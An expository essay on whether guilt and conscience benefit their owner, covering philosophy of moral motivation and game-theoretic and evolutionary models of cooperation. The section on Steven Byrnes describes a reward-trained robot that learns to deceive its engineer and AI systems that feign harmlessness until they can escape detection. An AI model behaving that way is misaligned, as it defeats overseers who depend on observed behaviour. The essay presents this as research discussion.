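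Dill and Darwall argue that other motives can keep a person from doing what she thinks wrong only by coincidence. A contractor who returns money because she likes the client, or fears a bad review, will stop returning it when she dislikes the client or has no reviews to fear. Dill and Darwall don't claim that conscience is the only source of good conduct, or that it is especially strong. A motive that agrees with duty only by coincidence can still be dependable. A father's love will get his baby fed more dependably than most people's sense of duty would. Love and duty may conflict if a neighbour's child needs the last of the medicine more than his own does, but that might never happen.

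The people Harman describes admit the fault, make amends and adopt the standard, which is nearly everything on Dill and Darwall's list. They leave out only the painful self-blame, which Dill and Darwall consider essential. Harman could ask what a client still lacks once he has his money, an apology, and a promise that the contractor will in fact keep. Perhaps he lacks assurance, because anyone can apologise and he can't yet know that she will keep her promise. That would be a practical drawback of feeling no guilt, but it wouldn't make her less moral.

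### Reasons in place of empathy

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002) that empathy is not the foundation of moral agency. Researchers had described both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing what is right. In her view, they want to find out what they have reason to do and then do it, even if they have to reason explicitly about things others grasp at once. She thought psychopaths lack this concern for reasons, however well they read other people. She took the comparison to favour Kant, who based morality on reason, over Hume, who based it on feeling.

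The comparison now looks too simple, because many autistic people who find it hard to tell what someone feels are distressed once they know. Sympathy may explain some of the conduct that Kennett credits to reasons. Her argument also concerns empathy, and people with little empathy can still feel plenty of guilt. The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives an example in the extracts published as *Not By Empathy Alone*. You may share your friend's delight that you ate the last cookie, yet still feel guilty that you didn't offer it to him. Prinz thinks that emotions such as guilt and anger motivate people to act morally far more than empathy does. According to the research he cites, empathetic people are no more likely than others to help when helping takes even a small effort, such as crossing a street. So even if Kennett is right about what morality requires, the people who show a concern for reasons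 may also feel guilt.

A person who relied on principles alone might also have trouble applying them. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, describes people who, after certain brain injuries, see the lines and colours of a painting but not the bowl of fruit it depicts. She imagines giving one of them a rule book that lists the shapes of familiar objects as positions on a grid. He could work out what a few simple pictures showed, but he would need an enormous book for the rest. Denham follows the philosopher Iris Murdoch in thinking that we normally notice cruelty or kindness as directly as we see the fruit. This seems especially true of courtesy. It would be hard to write a rule that the contractor could use to predict which joke about a client's taste in tiles would amuse the client and which would humiliate him.

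### Three contractors who feel no guilt

Three hypothetical contractors never feel guilty, but they have different reasons for behaving well. The benevolent contractor cares how other people's lives go. The principled contractor follows rules that she thinks everyone should follow, such as returning what isn't hers. The prudent contractor cares only about herself, and behaves well when doing so benefits her.

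Suppose first that the client sits with the contractor at the kitchen table, checking the payment, and both of them notice the extra $400. All three contractors would give it back, so the client can't tell them apart, though the prudent one may be the most charming about it because she wants the credit. He would learn more by suggesting something disreputable, such as splitting the savings from an illegal shortcut in the wiring. The prudent contractor would compare her share with the risk of an inspection, so being watched makes her only as honest as the person watching. The benevolent contractor would think of the children who sleep upstairs, and the principled contractor would refuse to break the rule.

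Now suppose only the contractor has discovered the $400, and she knows the client will never notice. The prudent contractor keeps it, like the sensible knave. The principled contractor returns it if she cares enough about the rule to give up $400 even though she doesn't fear guilt. Harman and Kennett make it believable that such people exist, but don't show that they are common.

The benevolent contractor's choice depends on who needs the money. If the client is struggling, she returns it, but if he owns three houses, she may give it to a hospice and feel no guilt. She considers what would be best but not what she owes him, which is the gap Dill and Darwall describe. She may also sympathise most with whoever is nearest. Prinz recounts an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people read about Sheri, who was waiting for medical treatment. Most declined to move her ahead of patients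 in greater need, but an overwhelming majority of those whom the researchers had encouraged to empathise with her moved her up. A contractor who had spent three weeks around the client might favour him over the hospice in the same way.

In the last case, a court appoints the contractor as guardian of an elderly neighbour with advanced dementia and no family. She decides where he lives, what he eats and what to tell him. He can neither reward nor punish her, and by evening he has forgotten how she treated him. She sends the court a page of accounts once a year.

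The prudent contractor keeps perfect accounts, but she stops visiting him and speaking to him kindly when it bores her, because no one checks. The principled contractor keeps her promises to him even though he has forgotten them, as long as her principles cover him. If she thinks people owe one another fair dealing because both sides gain by it, she may conclude that she owes him nothing. Even if she believes that everyone deserves respect, she may not know what to do when he wakes up frightened in the night.

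The benevolent contractor sits with him until he falls asleep again. She is the best of the three at keeping him comfortable, but she may manage him too much. When he asks for his wife, who died years ago, she says his wife is at the shops. When his mind is clear one morning, he says he wants to go home, and she is tempted to soothe him without considering whether he could. If contentment is all she wants for him, she has little reason not to sedate him. A guardian who thought she was still accountable to him would at least have to ask whether he would have agreed.

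### An imagined audience

People with an ordinary conscience often behave well when nobody is watching, perhaps because they imagine an observer. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes that the human brain has a built-in "approval reward". When two people are paying attention to each other, each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The response then spreads to occasions when the other person is absent and their reaction is only imagined. On this account, people therefore take pride in following norms even when they are alone.

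Byrnes argues that rewarding someone for following rules wouldn't normally have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes predicts that the robot will come to want her to notice it following rules, rather than to value rule-following itself, and that it will deceive her if that works just as well. The engineer can reward only what she sees, so the robot gains nothing by complying unseen and ends up with the same motive as the prudent contractor. Approval reward, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts and plans. A contractor who is only thinking of keeping the $400 can picture the client's disappointment, and it feels bad.

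The brain circuit in Byrnes's theory is hypothetical, and Heyes explains similar behaviour by general-purpose learning. One of Byrnes's readers objected that he uses approval to explain so much, including why people save up for a car, that it is hard to say what his theory predicts that a rival theory doesn't. Another pointed out that the same motive can stop people from doing good. Doctors who expected ridicule for fussing over clean hands had a reason not to ask whether washing them would save patients. An imagined audience, like Huck Finn's conscience, can share the moral faults of the people it is based on.

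In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes an argument about power between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, and that he pictures this because it could happen. Someone powerful enough to be sure of getting away with it might stop picturing it, and unchecked power does often corrupt people. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will catch them. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for thirty years and stayed "pretty sane and humble", though the opponents Lee detained without trial in Singapore would dispute this.

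An imagined audience is also easy to replace. A reader of the 2025 essay reported replacing the imagined judge with a fictional type of person they had chosen, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for almost the first time. If the pessimist is right, even a guardian with a normal conscience might grow careless after several years without visitors.

Byrnes developed these ideas because he worries about artificial intelligence. He expects that future systems which learn mainly from rewards will lack approval reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do, and that such systems will exploit people ruthlessly. He grants that today's language models behave more like humans because they learn by imitating people, but doubts that this approach will lead to human-level general intelligence. One reader objected that he treats ruthlessness as the natural state of intelligence,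 when the only generally intelligent beings we know of are mostly sociable. Byrnes answered that about 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, and that the others can switch off their compassion towards enemies. Another reader doubted that approval reward would help, since an AI system might care no more about human approval than people care whether birds approve of their lunch. A third expected companies to prefer systems that don't frighten their customers. Byrnes replied that a dangerous system would act harmless until it could get away with something worse.

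### Where good behaviour keeps paying

The case for the prudent contractor is stronger than the example of the unobserved $400 suggests, because in most of life other people notice how we behave. In a peaceful society with working courts, most people do better by being useful to others than by robbing them. If she lives for years among the same people, and they react quickly to bad behaviour and remember it, she could be a considerate neighbour all her life without feeling any guilt, much as selfish players can keep cooperating in a repeated game.

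One of Byrnes's readers went further and argued that nobody can foresee which kindness will matter. The waiter you tip today, in a restaurant you will never visit again, might save you from a mugger tonight. A clever enough agent might therefore adopt other people's standards as a general policy, purely out of self-interest. Byrnes replied by comparing this policy to a rule of always wearing boots in the snow. He used to follow that rule, but now that he understands the reason for it, he does better by sometimes leaving the boots off. Likewise, someone who understands why honesty benefits her will be dishonest when honesty doesn't. Like the knave, though, she may misjudge which exceptions are safe.

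The defence also depends on other people supplying rewards and punishments. Byrnes argues that institutions work because nearly all police officers, judges and tax officials follow the norms willingly, which lets them find and remove the few who don't. If they were all prudent in the contractor's sense, every inspector would need another inspector to watch him. Dill and Darwall cite experiments in which people paid to punish uncooperative players they would never meet again, which a purely prudent player wouldn't do. So the prudent contractor behaves well partly because other people enforce norms even when it leaves them worse off. This enforcement doesn't help her neighbour with dementia unless one of those people checks how he is living.

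## Mathematical models of when a conscience pays

The prudent contractor is at a disadvantage even if nobody ever catches her cheating, because people who know her character can predict what she will do and may refuse to deal with her. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this disadvantage to find out how strong, common and visible a conscience must be for its owner to gain from it.

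### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to. Both know that she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free, so he reluctantly decides to kill her. Schelling's solution is for her to confess to something shameful, or to do something shameful while the kidnapper takes photographs. He could then blackmail her if she talked, which makes her promise believable and saves her life.

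Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, calls this a commitment problem. People face one when they would gain by binding themselves to do something that will later be against their interest. In his example, Smith wants Jones's $200 leather briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back and send Smith to jail for 60 days, but he will lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no future thefts to deter. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, Smith can safely take the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to give up a day's earnings, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't have to go to court.

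Guilt can support promises the way anger supports threats. Suppose the contractor can start a job only if the client gives her $2,000 in advance for materials. She will make $1,000 if she finishes the job, or $2,000 if she disappears with the advance, and the client can't trace her. If she cares only about money, she will disappear. A client who knows this won't hire her, so she earns nothing. But suppose disappearing would make her feel as bad as losing $1,500. Disappearing is then worth only $500 to her, so she would rather finish the job. A client who knows this will hire her, so having a conscience makes her $1,000 better off.

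In this example she benefits before any temptation arises, because the client hires her. She had no such benefit in the case of the unnoticed $400, where her conscience could only cost her money. But the client has to know she has a conscience. If he can't tell her from a cheat, he keeps his $2,000 and she gains nothing from being honest.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked which disposition a rational person would choose if she cared only about achieving her own aims. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her aims best at each moment, so she defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate and expects both of them to gain, and otherwise defects.

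Gauthier's payoffs are 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 each for mutual cooperation, 1/3 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Players meet at random and play once. They are "translucent", which means that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. The result depends on three quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
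- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for one of her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her.

In every other case both players defect and get 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains a further 2/3 when he exploits someone, which has probability *rq*. Their average payoffs are therefore:

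Constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. More generally, if the payoff is *c* for mutual cooperation and *d* for mutual defection, on a scale where the exploiter gets 1 and the victim 0, *p*/*q* must be greater than (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/[*r*(*c* − *d*)].

| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times larger *p* must be than *q* |
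|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time (*p*) and are exploited by straightforward maximisers 20% of the time (*q*). If constrained maximisers make up half the population, their average payoff is 0.43, against 0.40 for straightforward maximisers. If they make up only a fifth, the averages are 0.33 and 0.36. Constrained maximisers do better only when they are more than a third of the population. A lone constrained maximiser does worse than the straightforward maximisers around it unless they never manage to fool it.

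Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other mistakes her for a cheat and defects. With Gauthier's payoffs, such accidents don't hurt constrained maximisers as a group, because the defector gains 2/3 and the cooperator loses 1/3 compared with mutual defection.

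Franssen still found the argument defective, because Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. According to Franssen, one can argue that this works only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses at once, nobody can treat *r* as given, because it depends on what the others choose. Each person may then have reason to do whatever they expect the others to do, whether that is choosing honesty or cheating.

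It is also unclear why a constrained maximiser would still cooperate when the time comes to act. If her partner is about to cooperate, she can get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating. Gauthier held that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But someone who cares only about her own aims, and who recalculates at that moment, is in the same position as the sensible knave. In a 2013 essay looking back on the book, Gauthier gave up constrained maximisation.

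### Frank's visible guilt

Frank's model has an answer to this difficulty, because his honest people have feelings that make cheating less attractive. Most economic models fix people's tastes in advance. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, instead asked which tastes would help people solve commitment problems. For example, people have good reason to trust someone who blushes when she lies, even though the blush may expose and embarrass her.

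Schelling and others had already noticed that an apparently irrational disposition can benefit its owner, but Frank thought they had neglected whether other people can detect it. Guilt has to be visible, since a client can't reward a conscience he doesn't know about. It also has to be hard to fake. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that if cheats could easily copy the signs of honest feeling, people would stop relying on those signs, and nobody would gain by showing them.

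Detecting cheats may take effort, which allows honest people and cheats to coexist. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of a teachers' manual for Frank's economics textbook, works through an example. Two cooperators who deal with each other get 6 each, and two cheats get 4 each. If a cooperator deals with a cheat, the cooperator gets 0 and the cheat gets 8. For a price of 1, cooperators can buy goggles that show them who is a cheat. Whichever type earns more on average becomes more common.

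If the cooperators buy goggles, they deal only with each other, and each earns 6 and keeps 5 after paying for the goggles. The cheats are left to deal with each other and get 4 each. If the cooperators don't buy goggles and deal with whoever comes along, each earns 6 multiplied by the share of cooperators in the population. Goggles are therefore worth buying as long as that share is below 5/6, or about 83%. The break-even share is 1 minus the cost of the goggles divided by the payoff from mutual cooperation. If cooperation paid 4 instead of 6, cooperators would stop buying goggles at 75%.

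Once cooperators make up more than 5/6 of the population, they stop checking and the cheats can exploit them. At 90%, cooperators average 5.4 and cheats 7.6, so cheats become more common until checking is worthwhile again. Below 5/6, cooperators get 5 and cheats get 4, so cooperators become more common. The population ends up with close to five cooperators for every cheat.

In this model, people with a conscience earn enough to survive, but in the long run they can't earn more than cheats, since the more profitable type would keep spreading. The balance between the two also depends on the cost of checking. If the goggles were free, cooperators would always use them and the cheats would die out. Without goggles, cheats would earn more than cooperators whatever their shares of the population, and the cooperators would die out. Cooperators would also die out if two cheats earned 5.5 each from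 dealing with each other, because a cooperator has only 5 left after paying for her goggles. So cooperators survive only if the extra they earn from cooperation, compared with mutual cheating, is more than the cost of finding an honest partner.

Rare cooperators do well in Frank's model and badly in Gauthier's, because Frank's players can turn a partner down and Gauthier's have to play with whoever they meet. The contractor's trade is closer to Frank's model, since she and her clients can look elsewhere. But the goggles in Frank's model cost the same however rare honest people are, whereas in a town with one other honest person, she might spend years looking for him.

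Many people experience norms as external demands that bind everyone, whatever their group. Khan argues in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* that such norms commit cooperators and so lead them to deal mainly with each other.

### Cheats who pass as honest

Collins admires Frank's book but doubts that emotions are hard enough to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) is more dismissive. He says game theorists use the term "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the idea that people can reliably read each other's intentions. He adds that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit.

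Frank's model includes cheats, so successful deceit doesn't refute it. The outcome depends on what share of cheats get past the goggles. Suppose one in ten passes as honest. If cooperators are half the population, about 91% of the partners they accept are honest, and cooperators average slightly more than cheats (4.45 after paying for the goggles, against 4.36). If cooperators fall below about 45% of the population, too many of the partners they accept are cheats, and cooperators do worse than cheats. If one cheat in five can pass, cooperators do worse whatever their share of the population.

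Successful mimics would also tend to become more common. When half the population are cooperators and one cheat in ten passes as one, a mimic earns about 7.6 and an obvious cheat earns 4. An obvious cheat would therefore have reason to learn mimicry if learning it lowered their payoff by less than 3.6. Frank's argument holds only if honest feelings are so hard to imitate that very few cheats manage it, or if learning to imitate them lowers a cheat's payoff by more than the mimicry adds. Whether real observers can pick out cooperators is an empirical question.

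Collins suggests that cheats may instead stay rare because people eventually find them out. One successful deception may ruin a cheat's future opportunities. If so, a cheat's reputation protects honest people more than their ability to read his face does.

### What guilt does to the prisoner's dilemma

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) object to the game theory behind Frank's model. They argue that Frank, especially in his later revisions, has to rely on a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and they accept Binmore's 1994 criticism that no consistent mathematics can allow it. Since players in a prisoner's dilemma always prefer to defect, someone who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator is playing a different game.

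The dollar payoffs from the first section show the difference. Suppose both players would feel guilty about defecting against a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad as losing $3. The $5 they would get by defecting is then worth $2 to them, which is less than the $3 they get by cooperating. If the other player defects, they still prefer to defect, because $1 is better than nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as she is sure the other will.

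Ross and Dumouchel think that emotions can commit people in assurance games, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In their view, an emotion is a public signal whose meaning comes from culture, and Frank was wrong to treat emotions as states inside a person. These signals help people settle which game they will play. A contractor who looks uncomfortable when a client jokes about cheating his plumber may be showing the client that she treats a job as a joint undertaking.

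This criticism seems to damage Gauthier more than Frank. Gauthier's constrained maximiser wants exactly what a cheat wants but still passes up the larger payoff, whereas guilt makes cheating less rewarding to the person who feels it. Frank can therefore consistently use money to determine who prospers and money minus guilt to determine what people do. The players still face a prisoner's dilemma in money, but guilt turns it into an assurance game when they decide how to act.

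Ross and Dumouchel are right, though, that guilt still leaves the players with a problem, because two people with strong consciences may both defect if each expects the other to cheat. In the example, a player expects to do better by cooperating only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that her partner will cooperate. She gains the extra $2 from having a conscience only if her partner also has a conscience, or some other reason to cooperate, and each believes this of the other.

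### Reputation in place of feeling

Binmore thinks repeated dealings explain most cooperation without appeal to conscience. He relies on the folk theorem, which extends the earlier point about tit-for-tat to other strategies that punish defectors.

Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studies a large population in which people either play tit-for-tat or always defect. Cooperation spreads if the share playing tit-for-tat is above a tipping point and collapses if it is below. With the dollar payoffs above and ten rounds per pair, the tipping point is only about 6%. Two tit-for-tat players earn $30 each over the ten rounds, and two defectors earn $10 each. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player earns $9 and the defector earns $14. If a tenth of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players therefore average $11.10 and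 the defectors average $10.40. If each pair meets for just three rounds, the tipping point rises to a third.

Punishing defectors more heavily also helps, although Kangas finds sharply diminishing returns. Honesty can therefore be profitable, with or without a conscience, when dealings last a long time and retaliation is likely.

Binmore also uses repeated play to explain why people cooperate with strangers in laboratories. He reports that a little over half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they are applying habits from everyday life, where they will meet the same people again. In support, he cites an experiment that the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran among the Orma in East Africa, in which players could contribute to a shared pot or keep their money. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village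 collections that pay for things like schools. The Orma contributed generously even though the experiment, unlike real village collections, had no penalty for giving nothing.

Cooperation declines as subjects gain experience of games like this with new partners. Binmore cites two surveys of the research in which 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing. This casts doubt on the idea that the early generosity came from a firm conscience. It doesn't show that guilt has no effect outside the laboratory, though, because people who contribute nothing after watching others do the same may not think they are wronging anybody.

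Frank can point out that reputation works less well on impatient people. Suppose defecting brings in an extra $2 now and costs $2 in every later round. A person who values each round at 90% of the one before counts the future loss as $18 and cooperates. If she values each round at only 40%, she counts the loss as $1.33 and defects. Guilt as bad as losing $1 would change her mind, because she would feel it immediately. According to Collins, Frank thinks guilt matters most for people who give present gains too much weight.

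According to Collins, Frank argues that evolution produced guilt instead of making people patient because it builds on whatever is already there and doesn't find perfect solutions. Collins imagines a history, which he admits may be untrue, in which impatience served people well before they had regular chances to trade. In this story, people whose guilt held them back from quick gains later did better, while impatience stayed useful in other settings. Collins also thinks Frank underestimates the role of calculation, since people behave better when they are more likely to be caught, and people with higher IQs are more trustworthy without, in his view, being more emotional.

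In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, anthropologists Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitments from objective ones. If a person's commitment is only subjective, the only penalty for breaking it is feeling bad. Breaking an objective commitment brings external penalties, including damage to her reputation. In some savings clubs, for example, each member pays into a pool at every meeting, and one member takes the whole pool home. Someone who has already had her turn would gain by dropping out, but those still waiting for theirs would be furious.

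Fessler and Quintelier argue that objective commitments, such as contracts, give other people more reliable signals than a conscience does. A client can read a contract that makes the contractor pay if she walks off the job, but he has to guess at her conscience. Somebody has to write and enforce the contract, though, and it covers only what they thought to include. Guilt may still affect the work she does behind the plaster, which neither the client nor a court will inspect.

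### Guilt and virtue for a whole society

Gauthier and Frank ask whether a conscience benefits its owner, while Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, ask which moral feelings would be best for society as a whole. They imagine a planner who decides what makes people feel guilty and what makes them feel virtuous, meaning pleased to have behaved well.

In their model, an act benefits the person who does it by *u* and harms other people by *h*. Ideally, people would act only when *u* was greater than *h*, but without moral feelings they act whenever *u* is above zero. The planner can attach guilt of strength *g* to acting and virtue of strength *v* to refraining. People then act only if *u* is greater than *g* + *v*, so a unit of guilt and a unit of virtue deter them equally well.

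The planner faces three limits. Teaching people to feel guilt or virtue takes effort. People can feel only so much of either before they become numb to it. The feelings also attach to broad classes of acts, so a person feels as guilty about a harmless lie as about a damaging one of the same class. Even the best system will therefore stop some lies that would have done good, and make people feel guilty about others they tell anyway. The planner counts guilt as a loss, because it hurts, and feelings of virtue as a gain.

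People feel guilt when they break a moral rule and virtue when they follow it. Suppose that a feeling of strength 10 keeps 95 people out of 100 from jumping a queue. If that feeling is guilt, only the 5 who push in feel it, for a total of 50 units. If it is virtue, the 95 who wait all feel it, for a total of 950 units. The behaviour is the same either way, but virtue uses nineteen times as much of people's capacity to feel.

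Now suppose that a feeling of strength 10 persuades only 5 people out of 100 to give most of their wealth to the poor. If the planner uses guilt, the 95 who keep their money suffer 950 units of it. If she uses virtue, the 5 who give enjoy 50 units. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that guilt suits rules that most people will follow and virtue suits conduct that few people will manage. Ordinary morality seems to fit this conclusion, since people who jump queues tend to feel guilty but people who wait in line rarely feel proud of it.

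The case against rewarding everyone in the queue assumes that people grow numb to feeling virtuous. If they never did, the planner would want to spread that pleasure as widely as the resources for teaching allowed. The case for sparing the 95 who keep their money from guilt doesn't need such an assumption, because guilt is painful however much of it people can feel.

The best amount of guilt may be smaller than the harm it prevents. In Kaplow and Shavell's worked example, the gain from an act ranges from −1 to 1 and is most often near zero, while the average harm is 1. The best strength of guilt is 0.5, which stops three quarters of the acts that would otherwise tempt people. In one situation out of eight, someone still acts and feels guilty. At this strength, each small extra unit of guilt would prevent harm worth 0.5, but it would also add 0.125 in pain for those who act anyway and use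 0.375 in teaching resources. These losses equal the benefit, so a planner would not make guilt any stronger.

Sometimes it is better to make guilt stronger than the harm. Suppose an act does harm of 10 and a few people would gain 11 from it. If the guilt is also 10, they go ahead, and the total is 11 − 10 − 10, or −9. If the guilt is 11, they don't act and the total is zero. A tax of 10 would let them act without this waste, because somebody else would receive the money, whereas nobody receives anything from guilt.

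Kaplow and Shavell also ask why the planner wouldn't just teach the Golden Rule, which covers every case. Part of their answer resembles Hare's argument for simple principles. They add that young children would find the rule hard to learn, and that people would keep falling short of it and use up their capacity for guilt on minor failings.

No such planner exists, and Kaplow and Shavell don't claim that actual moral systems are the best possible. Parents, churches and governments all teach guilt for their own purposes. They all draw on the same limited capacity for guilt, so together they may overuse it, as herders overgraze a shared pasture. Huck Finn's teachers made a worse mistake by leaving Jim's welfare out of the calculation.

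Even a perfect system might leave an individual worse off for having a conscience. The contractor benefits when her suppliers feel guilty about cheating her, but her own guilt costs her the client's $400. A sensible knave could welcome the planner's rules and hope that his own upbringing failed. Blame might restrain him, but Kaplow and Shavell point out that it works only if other people know what he did and are willing to blame him, and if he cares what those people think. They suggest that parents may still have a selfish reason to raise honest children, because children known to be honest may get better opportunities. But other people must be able to tell them from children who have only learned to look honest.

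## Evolutionary and computer models of guilt

In Frank's example of the goggles, whichever type earned more became more common. Evolutionary game theorists simulate the same kind of contest with more types and over many rounds, so that agents can wrong each other, make amends and fall out again. Each agent follows one strategy and scores points in a game, usually a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Occasionally an agent compares its score with another's and may copy the other's strategy, so high-scoring strategies tend to spread. The copying can represent people imitating successful neighbours or parents passing traits to their children.

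These agents are a few lines of code and feel nothing, but the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) that the models can still help explain guilt. She points out that guilt causes behaviour, and that a model can show when that behaviour benefits the individual. If apologising benefits people under certain conditions, and guilt makes them apologise, then guilt should benefit them under those conditions too.

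### Guilt as a price

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) builds guilt into the agents' scores. Each agent counts the rounds in which it defected and has a guilt threshold. When the count reaches the threshold, a guilt-prone agent loses points to bring the count down, and it may also change its behaviour. The threshold could be any number, but the paper studies only infinity, at which agents never lose points this way, and zero, at which they lose points as soon as they have defected once.

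Guilt can also be modelled as non-social or social. An agent with non-social guilt incurs a penalty whenever it has defected, whatever its partner is like. An agent with social guilt first checks whether a partner who defected is incurring a penalty too. If the partner isn't, the agent incurs no penalty and keeps defecting. Checking takes effort, which also reduces the payoff of an agent with social guilt.

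This gives six strategies. The names in the table are simpler than the abbreviations in the paper.

| Strategy | Pays for guilt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Never | Always cooperates |
| Guiltless defector | Never | Always defects |
| Non-social repeater | Whenever it defects | Always defects |
| Non-social reformer | After its first defection | Defects once, then cooperates |
| Social repeater | When it defects, unless its partner defects without guilt | Always defects |
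| Social reformer | After its first defection, unless its partner defects without guilt | Defects once, then cooperates if it has paid for guilt |

Cimpeanu and colleagues leave out a seventh type, which would feel guilty about defecting but never defects, because it would behave exactly like the cooperator. Their model therefore covers guilt that follows a wrong and does not represent anticipated guilt separately.

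### Ten rounds with a guiltless defector

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 4, while defecting changes neither score. Two cooperators then gain 3 points each per round, and two defectors gain none. If only one agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 4. Suppose also that the penalty for guilt is 1 point and that attending to the partner's guilt deducts 0.1 points.

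A non-social reformer plays ten rounds against a guiltless defector. Both defect in the first round and get nothing, and the reformer loses 1 point for its guilt. It then cooperates in the other nine rounds, losing 1 point each time while the defector gains 4. The reformer ends with −10 points and the defector with 36.

Two non-social reformers do much better. Each also gains nothing in the first round and loses 1, but then earns 3 per round for nine rounds and finishes with 26. The other totals below follow from the payoff formulas in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), the preprint of the same study.

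| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two guiltless defectors | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social reformer and guiltless defector | −10 | 36 |
| Two non-social reformers | 26 | 26 |
| Social reformer and guiltless defector | −1 | 0 |
| Social reformer and non-social reformer | 25.9 | 26 |
| Two social reformers | 25.9 | 25.9 |

The non-social reformers do well with each other but still die out, because guiltless defectors always score exactly 10 points more per partner. In a population split evenly between the two, reformers average 8 points per partner and defectors 18. If reformers make up 90%, the averages are 22.4 and 32.4. Agents therefore keep copying the defectors until no reformers are left and everybody scores nothing.

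Social reformers playing a guiltless defector lose only the 1 point deducted for ten rounds of attention, and the defector gains nothing from them. They earn more than the defectors once they make up about 4% of the population, because the gains from even a few meetings with each other outweigh such small losses.

But once no guiltless defectors are left, social reformers waste effort by attending to their partner's guilt, so the more trusting non-social reformers score 0.1 more and gradually replace them. A single guiltless defector can then exploit nearly everyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that populations can repeat this cycle indefinitely, much as Frank's cooperators stop buying goggles when cheats become rare.

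### When guilt survives

In what modellers call a well-mixed population, any agent can meet any other. To compare two strategies in it, Cimpeanu and colleagues ask which would earn more if each made up half of the population. Let *g* be the cost of guilt, *s* the cost of attending to the partner's guilt, *n* the number of rounds, *b* the benefit of cooperation to the partner and *c* its cost to the cooperator. Social reformers earn more than guiltless defectors if

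*g* + (*n* + 1)*s* < (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*)

and more than non-social repeaters, who feel guilty and carry on defecting, if

*g* > *c* + *s*/(*n* − 1).

With the numbers used above, guilt has to take away between about 1 and 26 points. Below the lower limit, an agent loses less by defecting and feeling guilty than by cooperating, so it does better to keep defecting. If the benefit of cooperation is 2 instead of 4, the upper limit falls to about 8. Social reformers can't pass both tests at once if attention takes away more than about 2.3 points with a benefit of 4, or 0.7 with a benefit of 2.

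These tests only compare strategies in pairs. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with all six strategies available. Each agent compares itself with another and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the other's lead in average points per round. It copies an equally successful agent half the time and one that averages one point more per round 73% of the time. Agents also occasionally switch strategy at random, which lets extinct strategies return.

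Social guilt did well in these simulations only when attention took away few points, and it did best when guilt took away about as many points as cooperating. Guilt that took away more points was worse for the guilty, even far below the upper limit of 26, because the reformers also have to compete with plain cooperators. Suppose guilt takes away 3 points and attention takes away none. Two social reformers who play each other then end with 24 points each, and two cooperators end with 30 each. In an even mixture the cooperators average 28 and the reformers 26, so the cooperators take over, and guiltless defectors then exploit them. Non-social guilt didn't evolve at any of the point losses that Cimpeanu and colleagues tried.

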